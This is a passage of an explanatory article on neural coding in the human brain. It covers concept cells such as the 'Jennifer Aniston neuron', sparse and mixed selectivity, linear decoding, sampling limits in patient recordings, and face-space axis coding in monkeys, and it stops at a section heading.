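# Concept cells, mixed selectivity and whether the brain's codes can be read

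## What it means to read a neural code

Concept cells are neurons in the human medial temporal lobe that respond to very different presentations of one person, place or thing, and to few of the other items tested. The medial temporal lobe consists of the hippocampus, amygdala, entorhinal cortex and parahippocampal cortex, and people need it to form memories of events and facts. The best-known concept cell responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. By contrast, the firing of many neurons in prefrontal cortex depends on several things at once, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity, so no single label fits these neurons. Prefrontal cortex is the front part of the frontal lobe and is active during tasks that involve rules, working memory and choice. Both findings bear on how far an observer can work out what recorded brain activity represents.

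*Sparse coding* (Földiák and Endres, 2008) defines a neural code as a mapping from each item that a brain represents to a pattern of activity. Reading the code means working out the item from the activity. This starts with spikes, or action potentials, which are electrical pulses of about a millisecond. One neuron's spikes look much alike, so most analyses count them. The firing rate is the number of spikes divided by the time, so five spikes in half a second is a rate of ten spikes per second.

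Selectivity is the degree to which a neuron's firing differs between stimuli or conditions. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes a clear example, a neuron in a patient's left hippocampus. The patient saw 12 pictures, 35 times each, over 19 minutes. The neuron averaged only half a spike per second, but 45% of its spikes occurred in the one-twelfth of trials that showed a picture of Stonehenge.

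### Recording single neurons in patients

Scalp electrodes (EEG) track the timing of brain activity well but locate it poorly. Functional MRI locates it better, but it is slow and measures blood oxygen rather than firing. Neither method can pick out a single neuron. That requires putting a wire into the brain, which in humans is justified only for a medical reason. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* (Kubska and Kamiński, 2021) lists three such cases: surgery to place deep brain stimulators, trials of brain-computer interfaces for paralysed people, and epilepsy monitoring, which is by far the most productive.

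Drugs fail to control the seizures of about a quarter of people with epilepsy. Surgeons can sometimes help by removing the tissue where the seizures start, but they must first find it. When scalp recordings and brain scans don't clearly show where it is, they implant thin depth electrodes at several suspected sites and wait for seizures for a few days to a couple of weeks. In the meantime the patient is awake in a hospital bed and can look at pictures, follow spoken instructions and report what came to mind.

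The usual device is the Behnke-Fried electrode, a hollow, flexible probe with metal contacts for the clinical recording. A bundle of nine microwires, each 40 micrometres wide, runs through its core and sticks out a few millimetres beyond the tip. Eight wires record and the ninth serves as a reference. The data set *Human neuron activity during an 83-minute movie* (2026) contains recordings from 2,286 neurons in 29 patients, who had about ten bundles each. Clinical need alone determined where the bundles went, both in those patients and in the 17 patients in *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience* (2024).

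This rule means that researchers know the human medial temporal lobe comparatively well at the level of single cells because seizures often begin there, not because they had a theoretical reason to study it. The tissue also belongs to people with epilepsy, although Rey and colleagues note that usually only a few of the implanted sites are involved in the seizures.

A microwire picks up spikes from every neuron close enough to its tip, so researchers have to sort the spikes by neuron, a procedure called spike sorting. They filter the signal to keep frequencies between roughly 300 and 3,000 hertz, estimate the background noise and count each crossing of a threshold above it as a spike. Software then groups spikes with similar shapes into clusters, on the assumption that one neuron at a fixed distance from the wire produces one shape. A well-separated cluster is called a "single unit" and taken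 to be one neuron. When the shapes overlap too much to separate, researchers call the signal "multi-unit" activity from several neurons. Because units are inferred, sorting errors carry over into any label a unit later receives.

One of the recordings by Rey and colleagues shows how much can depend on sorting the spikes. A single wire in the hippocampus picked up 17,439 spikes in 16 minutes, and software sorted them into five clusters. One cluster held 4% of the spikes and responded strongly to a picture of Vladimir Putin. Another held 1%, about 170 spikes or one every five or six seconds, and roughly a fifth of those came around the times when a picture of the Taj Mahal was shown. The response to the Taj Mahal was not visible in the unsorted signal.

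Finding such responses also takes some luck in choosing the pictures. In a typical screening session, the patient sees about 100 pictures, each shown six times for one second. The experimenters choose celebrities, landmarks, animals and relatives to suit the patient, because these neurons respond more readily to personally relevant images. If nobody had included a picture of Stonehenge, the Stonehenge neuron would have seemed nearly silent.

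### The grandmother-cell dispute

Neuroscientists argued about cells of this kind long before they could look for them in people. In 1890 the psychologist William James imagined a "pontifical" cell that receives the effects of all the others and has consciousness attached to it. The physiologist Charles Sherrington rejected the idea in 1940 in favour of "a million-fold democracy whose each unit is a cell". *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces how the two positions later hardened.

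The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski made a serious case for specialised cells in 1967. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found that neurons at successive stages of the visual system respond to increasingly complex features, starting from spots and edges. Konorski supposed that this progression continues up to "gnostic" neurons for faces, hands, emotional expressions or places. He also drew on patients who could no longer recognise one category of thing after brain damage, and predicted that areas of cortex are devoted to such categories.

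The popular name "grandmother cell" comes from a joke Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In it, a neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a patient's mother, however she is shown, and destroys them. The patient still remembers the blintzes and the red dress but not who cooked or wore them. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. Even in the joke, thousands of cells represent each concept, so the common objection that a person would lose the concept of their grandmother if one neuron died doesn't apply.

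Horace Barlow took an intermediate position in 1972. He thought a single cell could not capture a percept with many aspects, and proposed a small group of "cardinal" cells instead, so named because there are more cardinals than popes. *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* (2020) quotes his view that perception rests on "a rather small number of neurons selected from a very large population" of mostly silent cells.

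The opposing view, which Gross calls ensemble coding, is that many cells together represent the grandmother and no single cell does. One neuron responds somewhat to wrinkles, another to white hair and a third to several old women, and only the pattern across all of them is unique to her. The monkey data available by 2002 fitted neither view neatly. Gross and his colleagues had found neurons in monkey temporal cortex that fired selectively to faces, but even the most selective of them usually fired, more weakly, to a variety of individual faces. He concluded that ensembles of specialised cells may represent a particular face.

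The term "grandmother cell" was part of the trouble. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, points out that nobody settled whether such a cell should respond to *my* grandmother or to *a* grandmother, or whether it should respond to her voice as well as her face. Barwich also insists that gnostic units and grandmother cells are different ideas, whereas Gross treats them as virtually identical.

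Local and distributed codes differ by degree. Földiák and Endres place codes on a scale by the average share of neurons that are strongly active for an item. Local codes, in which each neuron is active for at most one item, are at one end. Dense distributed codes are at the other, with about half the neurons active for any item and each neuron active for a great many items. Sparse codes, in which each item activates a small share of the neurons, lie near the local end but can still be distributed, since one neuron may be active for several items.

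Small movements along this scale greatly change how many items a population can represent. With 100 neurons that are each either on or off, a local code can represent 100 items. If every item switches on exactly five neurons, the number rises to about 75 million, and if any pattern is allowed, to about 10³⁰. Dense codes have more capacity than sparse ones, but Földiák, in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, rates them as slow to learn from and able to hold only one item at a time, while sparse codes are fast to learn from and can hold several.

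### Pure and mixed selectivity

How many items a neuron responds to is one matter. Whether its response to one variable depends on another is a separate one, and here Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, supply the standard definitions. Suppose an animal sees a picture of a cup or a key, inside a blue or a red border. Three invented neurons fire as follows, in spikes per second:

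| Picture and border | Neuron P | Neuron L | Neuron N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, blue | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Key, blue | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| Cup, red | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Key, red | 12 | 12 | 14 |

Neuron P has pure selectivity because its firing depends only on the picture. Neuron L has linear mixed selectivity because its firing is a weighted sum of separate effects. A key adds 6 spikes per second whatever the border color, and a red border adds 4 whatever the picture. Neuron N has nonlinear mixed selectivity. A key adds nothing when the border is blue and 12 spikes per second when it is red, so no sum of a "key effect" and a "red effect" reproduces its firing.

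Researchers apply the same test to real recordings by regression. In *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* (2025), for example, they fitted each neuron's firing rate first with two variables added together and then with an extra term for their interaction. In the notation of the example, with S for the picture and C for the border, the full model is

rate = b₀ + b₁S + b₂C + b₃(S × C).

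A pure neuron needs only b₁ or only b₂ besides the baseline b₀, a linear mixed neuron needs both, and a nonlinear mixed neuron needs b₃. This classification holds only for the variables in the model. Neuron P might turn out to be mixed if the experiment also varied the time of day.

The three kinds of neuron also differ in how they affect the population as a whole. In a space with one axis per neuron, each of the four conditions is a point. The arrangement of the points is the representational geometry, and the number of independent directions over which they spread is the dimensionality. With only pure and linear mixed neurons, the four points lie in a plane, however many neurons there are. Adding neuron N lifts one point out of the plane, so the four points form the corners of a tetrahedron and the dimensionality rises to three. Tye and colleagues argue that this higher dimensionality makes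 mixing useful for flexible behaviour.

### The linear readout

To recover a variable from many neurons at once, researchers usually fit a linear readout, or decoder, which multiplies each neuron's firing rate by a weight, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. For example, a decoder can tell whether the border is red by taking neuron L's firing rate minus 0.6 times neuron P's. The total is 0.8 for both blue conditions and 4.8 for both red ones, so any threshold between those values separates red from blue, even though neither neuron responds only to the border.

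Such a readout fails on some tasks. Suppose the animal must press a lever for a key in blue or a cup in red, and otherwise hold still. Logicians call this pattern "exclusive or". In any weighted sum of P and L, the two "press" totals add up to the same number as the two "hold" totals, so the "press" totals cannot both lie above a threshold while the "hold" totals both lie below it. With neuron N included, a threshold can separate them, because L minus N gives 6 and 4 for "press" and 0 and −2 for "hold".

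A nonlinear decoder can solve the problem without neuron N. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023), which concerns a navigation task with the same structure, makes the same point about real populations, noting that a nonlinear readout could combine purely selective cells to recover what a linear one cannot, and that the brain has mechanisms that might do this. Whether a variable counts as decodable therefore depends partly on which decoder the experimenter allows.

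Real neurons' responses also vary from trial to trial, and a linear readout can fit this noise. Given 100 neurons and 60 trials, it can almost always find weights that sort the trials perfectly into two groups, even if the groups were assigned by coin toss. Researchers therefore fit the readout on one set of trials and test it on held-out trials. For a two-way choice with equally frequent answers, guessing gets 50%, so only accuracy reliably above that on the held-out trials counts as evidence. Even then, success shows that the information is present in the recorded activity, not that the rest of the brain uses it.

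### Three senses of "readable"

People who call a neural code readable can mean different things. A code is *readable unit by unit* if each neuron can have one correct label. A variable is *decodable* if a trained readout can recover it from the population once the observer has named it. A system is *readable without labels* if an observer can discover which variables it represents without naming them in advance.

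Two neurons are enough to pull the first two senses apart. In code A, one neuron fires at 10 spikes per second for a key and is otherwise silent, and the other does the same for a red border. Both have correct labels. Code B carries the same information in a different arrangement:

| Picture and border | Code B, neuron 1 | Code B, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cup, blue | 0 | 5 |
| Key, blue | 5 | 10 |
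| Cup, red | 5 | 0 |
| Key, red | 10 | 5 |

Neuron 1 fires at the same rate to a key with a blue border and a cup with a red border, so neither "key" nor "red" is a correct label for it. Neuron 2 can't be labeled correctly in this way either. Yet both the picture and the border can be decoded perfectly from the two neurons together. Their rates add up to 15 for a key and 5 for a cup, and the difference between the rates gives the border color. Földiák and Endres state the general rule that an invertible linear transform of a code doesn't change which outputs a linear readout can produce, but can greatly change how sparse the code is.

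Decoding the picture and the border does not make code B readable without labels. The experimenter chose both variables and trained a readout for each. If the firing also varied slightly with the animal's hunger, which nobody had measured, both readouts could still be perfectly accurate and the hunger signal would look like noise. Tye and colleagues suspect that much of what physiologists used to call noise was signals from unmeasured variables. An observer who had only the firing rates would see four clusters of points at the corners of a square and might guess that there were two variables with two values each, but could not tell from the square that the code had anything to do with keys. Földiák and Endres write that the similarity between patterns in a code depends on "an interpretation of the code with respect to the world".

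Code A is not safe from this problem either. Its labels are correct, but somebody had to think of showing keys.

Suppose one animal uses code A to choose which lever to press, and another uses code B. With suitable connections from these neurons to the muscles, the two would make the same choices on every trial, and a psychologist watching them would say that both had the concept of a key. This is a behavioural concept, which we attribute to a learner based on how it sorts, names, infers and acts, whatever its internal code. If a learner, natural or artificial, behaves in all these ways as though it had our concepts, does it follow that its internals are readable unit by unit, decodable, or readable without labels?

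## Neurons that respond to one person

Concept cells are the strongest candidates for a code that can be read one neuron at a time, because each cell seems to have an obvious label. The idea grew out of a few odd observations. One neuron had responded only to three very different pictures of Bill Clinton, and another, in a different patient, only to pictures of the Beatles. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) described a systematic search for such neurons in eight patients over 21 recording sessions.

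### The 2005 experiment

Each search began with a screening session, usually early in the morning, in which the patient saw about 94 pictures and pressed a key to report whether each one contained a face. The team quickly identified the pictures that had made at least one unit respond. In a later testing session, they showed three to eight versions of each of those items, varying the clothes, pose and point of view as much as they could. They left as little time as possible between the two sessions, because a wire can stop picking up a neuron's signal within hours.

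They counted the spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared. To qualify as a response, the count had to exceed the neuron's average before the picture by five standard deviations and include at least two spikes. The two-spike minimum matters for very quiet neurons. The Jennifer Aniston neuron averaged 0.02 spikes in the baseline period, so a single spike would have met the first condition.

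Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and these responded on average to only 2.8% of the pictures shown. The most famous concept cell, the Aniston neuron, was in one patient's left hippocampus. It fired to all seven photographs that showed Jennifer Aniston by herself, with about five spikes each time between 300 and 600 milliseconds after the picture appeared. It fired weakly or not at all to the other 80 pictures, including photographs of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt.

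The team tested invariance with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. They set a threshold number of spikes and found the share of Aniston pictures that exceeded it (hits) and the share of other pictures that did (false positives). They then lowered the threshold step by step and plotted hits against false positives. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen Aniston picture evokes more spikes than a randomly chosen other picture, with ties counted as half. An area of 0.5 means that the neuron does not separate the two groups, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. The Aniston neuron's area was 1.00, with the Brad Pitt pictures counted among the others. The team then repeated the calculation for 99 random sets of seven pictures, all of which gave smaller areas. They classified a unit as invariant if its original area was larger than the areas for all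 99 of its random sets.

A neuron in another patient's right hippocampus passed the test for the actress Halle Berry, with an area of 0.99. It responded to photographs of her, to a drawing of her and to pictures of her in costume as Catwoman, but not to other drawings or to pictures of Catwoman without her. It also responded to the letters "Halle Berry". A third case, a multi-unit, responded to the Sydney Opera House and to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. It also responded to the words "Sydney Opera" but not to "Eiffel Tower".

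Of the 132 responsive units, 51 were invariant: 38 responded to particular people, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to foods. Eight of the 51 responded to two different individuals, or to an individual and an object, which fits poorly with the idea of one label per neuron. Responses to names were rarer. The team showed written names in 18 of the 21 sessions and found eight units that fired both to an individual and to that individual's name, but to no other name. These eight were 6% of the responsive units and less than 1% of all those recorded.

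In later recordings, some neurons also responded to sounds or smells. A neuron described in *An extension of the localist representation theory* responded to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her name, whether written or spoken by a computer. It also responded, more weakly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* reports a neuron in the amygdala that responded to a picture of a banana, the written word and the smell.

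### On or off

The ROC test shows that a neuron separates one person's pictures from the rest, but not that it fires equally to all of that person's pictures. In monkeys, neurons in inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, can keep responding most strongly to one object as it turns, but their firing rate varies with the angle and so still carries information about the view. Six presentations per picture were too few to tell whether human concept cells do the same.

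In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* (2020), Rey, Gori and colleagues presented each stimulus 30 times. For every person or thing, they used three pictures, the written name and a spoken name. Of 450 units from six patients, 35 responded. One was a hippocampal neuron whose firing rate rose from about 4 to 14 spikes per second in response to the pictures and names of the actor Jackie Chan.

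Most of these neurons were close to binary, firing at full strength or staying at baseline. When two pictures of the same person both evoked a response, the strength differed significantly in only 20% of pairs and the delay in 8%. A decoder could identify the picture from the spike count of a single presentation for only seven of the 35 units. Responses to a written name and a picture differed more often, in strength in 35% of pairs and in delay in 44%. Thirty presentations may be too few to detect some differences, but within vision these neurons discard most of the detail that a neuron in visual cortex keeps.

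In the same study, seven of the 35 units responded to more than one identity. The team also reanalyzed earlier recordings of neurons that responded to pictures of two different people or things. The strength of the two responses differed in only 14% of pairs, no more often than for two pictures of one person. An observer who sees such a neuron fire can therefore tell that one of its items is present, but usually can't tell which one from the firing rate.

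### The sampling problem

No experiment has come close to counting how many different things a concept cell responds to. Showing a patient 10,000 familiar things, six times each for one second, would take nearly 17 hours even without pauses, and a session lasts about half an hour.

A short session can make a neuron that responds to many things look as if it responds to only one. Suppose a person knows 10,000 things and a neuron responds to 0.5% of them, or 50. A session with pictures of 90 of those things will include, on average, 0.45 of the neuron's items. There is a 64% chance that it includes none, in which case the neuron will look unresponsive. There is a 29% chance that it includes exactly one, and only about a 7% chance that it includes two or more. So among neurons of this kind that respond during the session, about four in five will respond to just one item and appear to be specific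 to it.

The figure of 0.5% is close to a published estimate. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), analysed 1,425 units from 34 sessions. They defined a neuron's sparseness, *a*, as the fraction of all items to which it responds, and assumed that every neuron has the same *a*. If a neuron sees S pictures, the probability that it responds to exactly s of them is then

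P(s | a) = [S! / (s! (S − s)!)] × aˢ × (1 − a)ˢ⁻ˢ′,

where s′ in the last exponent stands for the responses, so that the exponent is the number of pictures without one.

For one response to 90 pictures at a sparseness of 0.5%, this comes to 90 × 0.005 × 0.995⁸⁹, which is the 29% above. Waydo and colleagues first treated every value of *a* as equally likely, then used the responses in each session to work out which values were more probable, and averaged the results. The mean was 0.54%, and they concluded that the true value most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%.

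Adults recognise perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 distinct objects. At 0.54%, each neuron would respond to between 50 and 150 of them, and each object would activate about five million of the roughly one billion neurons in the medial temporal lobes. Waydo and colleagues regarded the estimate as an upper bound because many neurons near an electrode never fire during a session, so are not counted, and because the pictures show things the patient knows well, which these neurons are more likely to respond to. They also allowed that the neurons might instead signal that something is familiar or recent, in which case each might respond to only a few of the hundreds of things the memory system is tracking at the time.

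The model was weakest in assuming that all neurons are equally sparse. At 0.54%, it predicts about 16 responsive units in a typical session, but the real sessions averaged eight. Magyar and Collins tested the assumption in *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014), using a later data set in which patients saw about 97 pictures per session. The table compares the responses of 1,194 hippocampal units with those expected if all neurons shared one sparseness and those expected if there were two groups of neurons. The expected numbers are calculated from their rounded fitted values.

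| Pictures that evoked a response | Units observed | Expected, all units at 0.26% | Expected, 94% of units at 0.1% and 6% at 2.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | 928 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 113 | 234 | 113 |
| 2 | 30 | 29 | 23 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 or more | 15 | 0 | 18 |

If all neurons responded to the same fraction of things, there could not be both many silent units and a few that respond to four pictures or more. A model with two groups of neurons fits the data well in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex, less well in the amygdala and poorly in the parahippocampal cortex. In this model, a typical hippocampal neuron would respond to about ten of 10,000 known things, and a neuron in the smaller group to about 260. The smaller group would still produce around three-fifths of all the responses in a session, so experimenters base their view of these neurons on an unrepresentative minority.

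The label "Jennifer Aniston neuron" identifies a neuron by the picture that led the experimenters to it. It doesn't show what else the neuron responds to, which is probably between several and a few hundred things. In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues denied having found "single neurons coding uniquely for discrete percepts". Some of their units responded to more than one individual, and they had tried only a tiny portion of the possible pictures. They also pointed out that finding any effective picture so quickly suggests that each neuron responds to several. In Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories*, Quian Quiroga used similar reasoning to argue that each person is represented by more than one neuron, since the chance of finding the only one would be tiny.

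### Associated items

The further items to which a concept cell responds are often connected with the first. A neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston also fired to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*, though not to the rest of the cast. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, describe another that responded to pictures of the actor Mr. T, to his written name and to the actor Dolph Lundgren. Both men fought Sylvester Stallone in *Rocky* films, but the neuron did not respond to Stallone. A third fired to the inside and outside of an aeroplane and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the comedy *Airplane!*

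No ordinary category fits these sets. "Cast of *Friends*" would include too many people, and no category covers Nielsen and a row of aircraft seats. Arruda and Quian Quiroga conclude that the neurons follow associations from the patient's own experience, although a rival account attributes some such responses to shared visual features. Another worry is that an experimenter who has seen which pictures a neuron responded to can nearly always think of a connection between them.

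In *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015) addressed that concern by creating the associations themselves. After screening 14 patients, they chose pairs of a person and a landmark in which a neuron responded to one but not the other. They pasted the person in front of the landmark so that the result looked like a holiday photograph. Patients saw these composites, then the separate pictures again, and had to say which person had been at which landmark.

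One hippocampal neuron fired at 13 spikes per second when the patient saw a picture of a family member and stayed at its baseline of about 4 for the Eiffel Tower. The patient then saw a composite picture of the two and learned the pairing after one viewing. From then on, the Eiffel Tower alone evoked about 8 spikes per second, while the average response to the other landmarks fell slightly. Of the 51 units that had responded to a picture before learning, 21 gained a similarly selective response to the paired picture, where chance would produce two or three. Of the 562 units that had responded to nothing beforehand, 12 gained a response, fewer than chance would produce.

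The neuron might fire to the Eiffel Tower only because the tower makes the patient think of the relative. If so, the response to the tower should come later than the response to the relative. It did in eight of the 21 units, but in the other 13 the delays did not differ reliably, which suggests that those neurons had come to respond to the new item directly. Either way, the change happened within a session of about half an hour, so a correct label for a neuron could become incomplete in that time. Nobody knows how long such additions last, because the recordings could not follow them over weeks or months.

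### Concept cells during sleep

Many of the original preferences are stable for at least a day. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, tracked 1,415 units in 17 patients through the night. In the evening, each patient learned an illustrated story made from 6 to 12 pictures that had evoked responses that morning, then recalled its items in order six times. Some of the neurons still responded to the same picture and name the following morning, almost 24 hours after the first screening.

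Niediek and colleagues also measured how many selective neurons meet the stricter definition of a concept cell. They found 339 units that responded to at least one picture in the evening or the next morning and set aside 25 that responded to more than one. Of the remaining 314, only 86 (27%) also responded to the written name of their picture, and the team called only these concept cells. The share was 43% in the amygdala, 32% in the hippocampus and 12% in the parahippocampal cortex. These figures are not directly comparable with the 6% from 2005, because the two teams selected their units differently. The sampling problem is also worse here, because the story contained at most a dozen items and so gave each neuron few chances to respond to a second one.

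During recall, concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more in the five seconds before their picture appeared on the screen, when the patient could rely only on memory. During deep sleep, pairs of hippocampal concept cells for items in the story tended to fire together. This tendency was strongest during sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts of fast oscillation that researchers link to the strengthening of memories. In these bursts, the average correlation between two concept cells' firing was 0.18, compared with 0.04 for unresponsive neurons with similar firing rates, though the 0.18 comes from only 13 pairs.

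In rats and mice, neurons called place cells each fire when the animal is in a particular location, and during later sleep they fire again in the order the animal visited those places. Niediek and colleagues looked for this replay in their patients and did not find it. Of 28 pairs of hippocampal neurons that fired in a consistent order during deep sleep, 11 matched the order of the story, compared with 14 expected by chance. An observer who could label every one of these neurons might learn from a night's recording who and what had been in the story, but not the order of events.

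### The case that the code serves memory

Quian Quiroga's argument about the function of concept cells starts from the idea of an explicit code. A code is explicit, in the 2005 paper's sense, if a very small number of neurons is enough to tell reliably whether a given person is present. The pixels of a photograph also contain the information that it shows Halle Berry, but extracting it takes a great deal of further processing. That processing has already happened by the time a concept cell responds to her. If the code were widely distributed, each neuron should respond to many pictures with similar features, but most neurons in the medial temporal lobe respond to almost none of the pictures shown.

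Concept cells fire too late to be responsible for recognising people, typically starting about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears. People who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still see and identify what is in front of them, but they lose the ability to form new memories. People tend to remember that they met a friend in a café and forget the angle of the friend's face, so a memory system can do without the detail that concept cells discard. Arruda and Quian Quiroga propose that each group of concept cells acts as a pointer to the fuller knowledge of a person stored in the rest of the cortex. When two items occur together, their groups come to share some neurons, which lets the hippocampus quickly link things that have nothing else in common.

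The learning experiment and the firing during recall both support this proposal. But all these results only correlate the neurons' firing with remembering, and none shows that a memory fails without those neurons. Some researchers also doubt the labels. György Buzsáki, who has studied the hippocampus for decades, told Quanta Magazine that both single neurons and populations represent concepts, and asked which matters more. He also finds it implausible that a limited number of hippocampal neurons could include separate sets for times, places, borders and concepts. Elizabeth Buffalo of the University of Washington suggests that one neuron may do different jobs in different tasks. If she is right, "concept cell" describes what a neuron was doing during the experiment. Researchers disagree about how much context alters these responses.

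### Other animals

Quian Quiroga hopes to prove that only humans have concept cells. If no other animal can represent concepts this way, he told Quanta Magazine, "this is the basis of our intelligence". The magazine calls the idea hotly debated.

Several contrasts with other animals support this view. Human concept cells have nearly binary responses, while neurons in monkey visual cortex have graded ones. Waydo and colleagues compared their estimate of under 1% with about 33% for neurons in the superior temporal sulcus of monkeys. Rodent place cells change their preferred locations when the animal enters a new environment, whereas human concept cells already had their preferences before the patient learned the story.

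None of these comparisons is quite fair. The monkey recordings come from visual areas that process information before it reaches the hippocampus, and human neurons in those areas might well give graded responses too. As for the 33% figure, Magyar and Collins warn that a common measure of sparseness, which gives values of 30% to 40%, may mostly reflect small variations among weak responses. Their own measure counts only strong responses. Sparse coding in the hippocampus is also not limited to humans. In birds that hide food, each hiding event has its own pattern of hippocampal activity, though these patterns represent events rather than individuals.

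Recordings from the monkey hippocampus test this more directly. Baraduc, Duhamel and Wirth (2019), in *Schema cells in the macaque hippocampus*, found that about a third of the cells fired in a similar way in a familiar landscape and a new one. The similarity depended on the layout and the task rather than on what the monkey saw at that moment, and they call these cells analogous to human concept cells. But the cells represent a position in a task rather than a person. The closest parallel comes from marmosets, small monkeys that live in family groups. Wirth (2023), in *Encoding identity in the marmoset*, summarizes the finding that cells in the hippocampus combine input from several senses to represent the identity of others.

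Monkeys' behaviour also supports this. *Rhesus Monkeys See Who They Hear* reports that rhesus monkeys spontaneously connect the voice of a familiar monkey with its face, which is good evidence that they have a behavioural concept of that individual. It therefore seems doubtful that only humans have neurons for individuals across the senses. It could still be true that only human neurons combine near-binary responses with such extreme selectivity and with links as arbitrary as the one between Leslie Nielsen and an aeroplane. To test this, experimenters would have to record from the hippocampus of monkeys while presenting a hundred or so familiar individuals and objects, as they do with patients.

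## Whether concept cells follow meaning or appearance

A neuron that fires to both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow may do so because the patient connects them through *Friends*, or because both are fair-haired women and the neuron responds to a type of face. Runnan Cao, Shuo Wang and their colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis argue that many neurons in the medial temporal lobe respond to appearance in this way. Quian Quiroga, the first author of the 2005 recordings, disagrees. The dispute is easier to follow with some background on how visual cortex, which sends signals to the medial temporal lobe, represents a face's appearance.

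### A direction in face space

Monkeys have several patches of visual cortex where neurons respond more to faces than to other things. For *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Chang and Tsao (2017) recorded from neurons in these patches. According to Scientific American's *How We Save Face*, they measured how a set of faces varied in 50 characteristics, including roundness, skin tone and the distance between the eyes, and used the results to generate 2,000 new faces. Each face is then a point in a 50-dimensional space.

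The neurons used axis coding. A neuron's firing rises steadily as faces move in one direction through the space, and stays the same as they move at right angles to it. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (2024) writes this as

r = c·f + c₀,

where r is the neuron's response, f lists the features of the face, c holds the neuron's weight for each feature and c₀ is a constant. Such a neuron has linear mixed selectivity for facial features.

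Suppose a neuron fires at 20 spikes per second to an average face, and adds 3 for each unit of extra roundness and 4 for each unit of extra distance between the eyes. It fires at 26 spikes per second to a face that is two units rounder than average, with ordinary eyes. It also fires at 26 to a face that is two units less round than average, with eyes three units further apart, although the two faces look nothing alike. Chang and Tsao built such pairs for real neurons and found that faces that looked drastically different evoked identical responses in single cells, so a person's name is the wrong label for one of these neurons.

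Recording from several neurons removes the ambiguity. Suppose a second neuron's firing rate rises by 4 for each unit of roundness and falls by 3 for each unit of eye distance, so that it fires at 28 to the rounder face and at 3 to the narrower one. For each face, an observer now has two equations, one from each neuron, and can solve them for the two features. *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas* describes the general method, which inverts the linear responses of a population to recover the list of features. Chang and Tsao used 205 neurons to reconstruct faces that a monkey had seen, and the reconstructions closely resembled the originals.

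In a commentary on *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Rossion and Taubert (2017) reject the claim that this work "cracked the code" for recognising individuals. They point out that researchers had long known that these neurons fire differently for different faces, and had already proposed that populations of them identify individuals. The early work on axis coding also used only unfamiliar faces, whereas concept cells respond mostly to people the patient knows.

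*Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026) reports that a monkey's face cell responds to faces along one axis and to other objects along an unrelated one. When the monkey is shown a face, the cell starts out on the object axis and switches to the face axis about 100 milliseconds after the picture appears, so a correct label for the cell would have to include the time.

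### Putting names to the axes

The 50 characteristics came from the experimenters. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, asked whether a computer could find suitable axes without anyone specifying them in advance. They trained an artificial network called a β-VAE on 2,100 unlabeled photographs of faces. The network compresses each photograph into a short list of numbers, then rebuilds the photograph from the list. A penalty during training pushes the numbers to vary independently, so that each comes to control a separate aspect of the picture.

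They compared the network's units with earlier recordings of 159 neurons from one face patch in two macaques. Many neurons matched a single unit well. One matched a unit that changed the face's apparent gender, and another matched a unit that added a smile. The match became much worse when the team replaced the real neurons with artificial ones, each a weighted mixture of the originals. A linear readout could extract nearly the same information from either set, so the drop suggests that individual neurons, not just the population, line up with meaningful axes. In terms of the key-and-border example, the face patch looks more like code A than code B.

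To find out what the units represented, Higgins and colleagues varied one unit at a time and asked 300 people to describe how the rebuilt face changed, choosing from 17 options. On average, 32% chose the most popular label for a unit, compared with about 12% expected from guessing. Agreement ranged from 11% to 71% across units, so people could not always say what the network had learned without labels.

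The team also rebuilt faces the network had not been trained on, using 12 neurons, each matched to one unit. The earlier reconstructions used 205 neurons, but this network had already learned from thousands of photographs what faces look like, so the neurons only had to supply 12 numbers. Those numbers don't describe a face completely. The hand-built model with 50 features explained more of the neurons' firing overall, and a single unit explained more than half of what that model explained for only about a tenth of the neurons. *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network* (Soulos and Isik, 2024) applied a similar network to human brain scans. Raters could interpret most of its dimensions, but a scan averages over far too many neurons to show whether single human cells follow them.

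### Regions in place of directions

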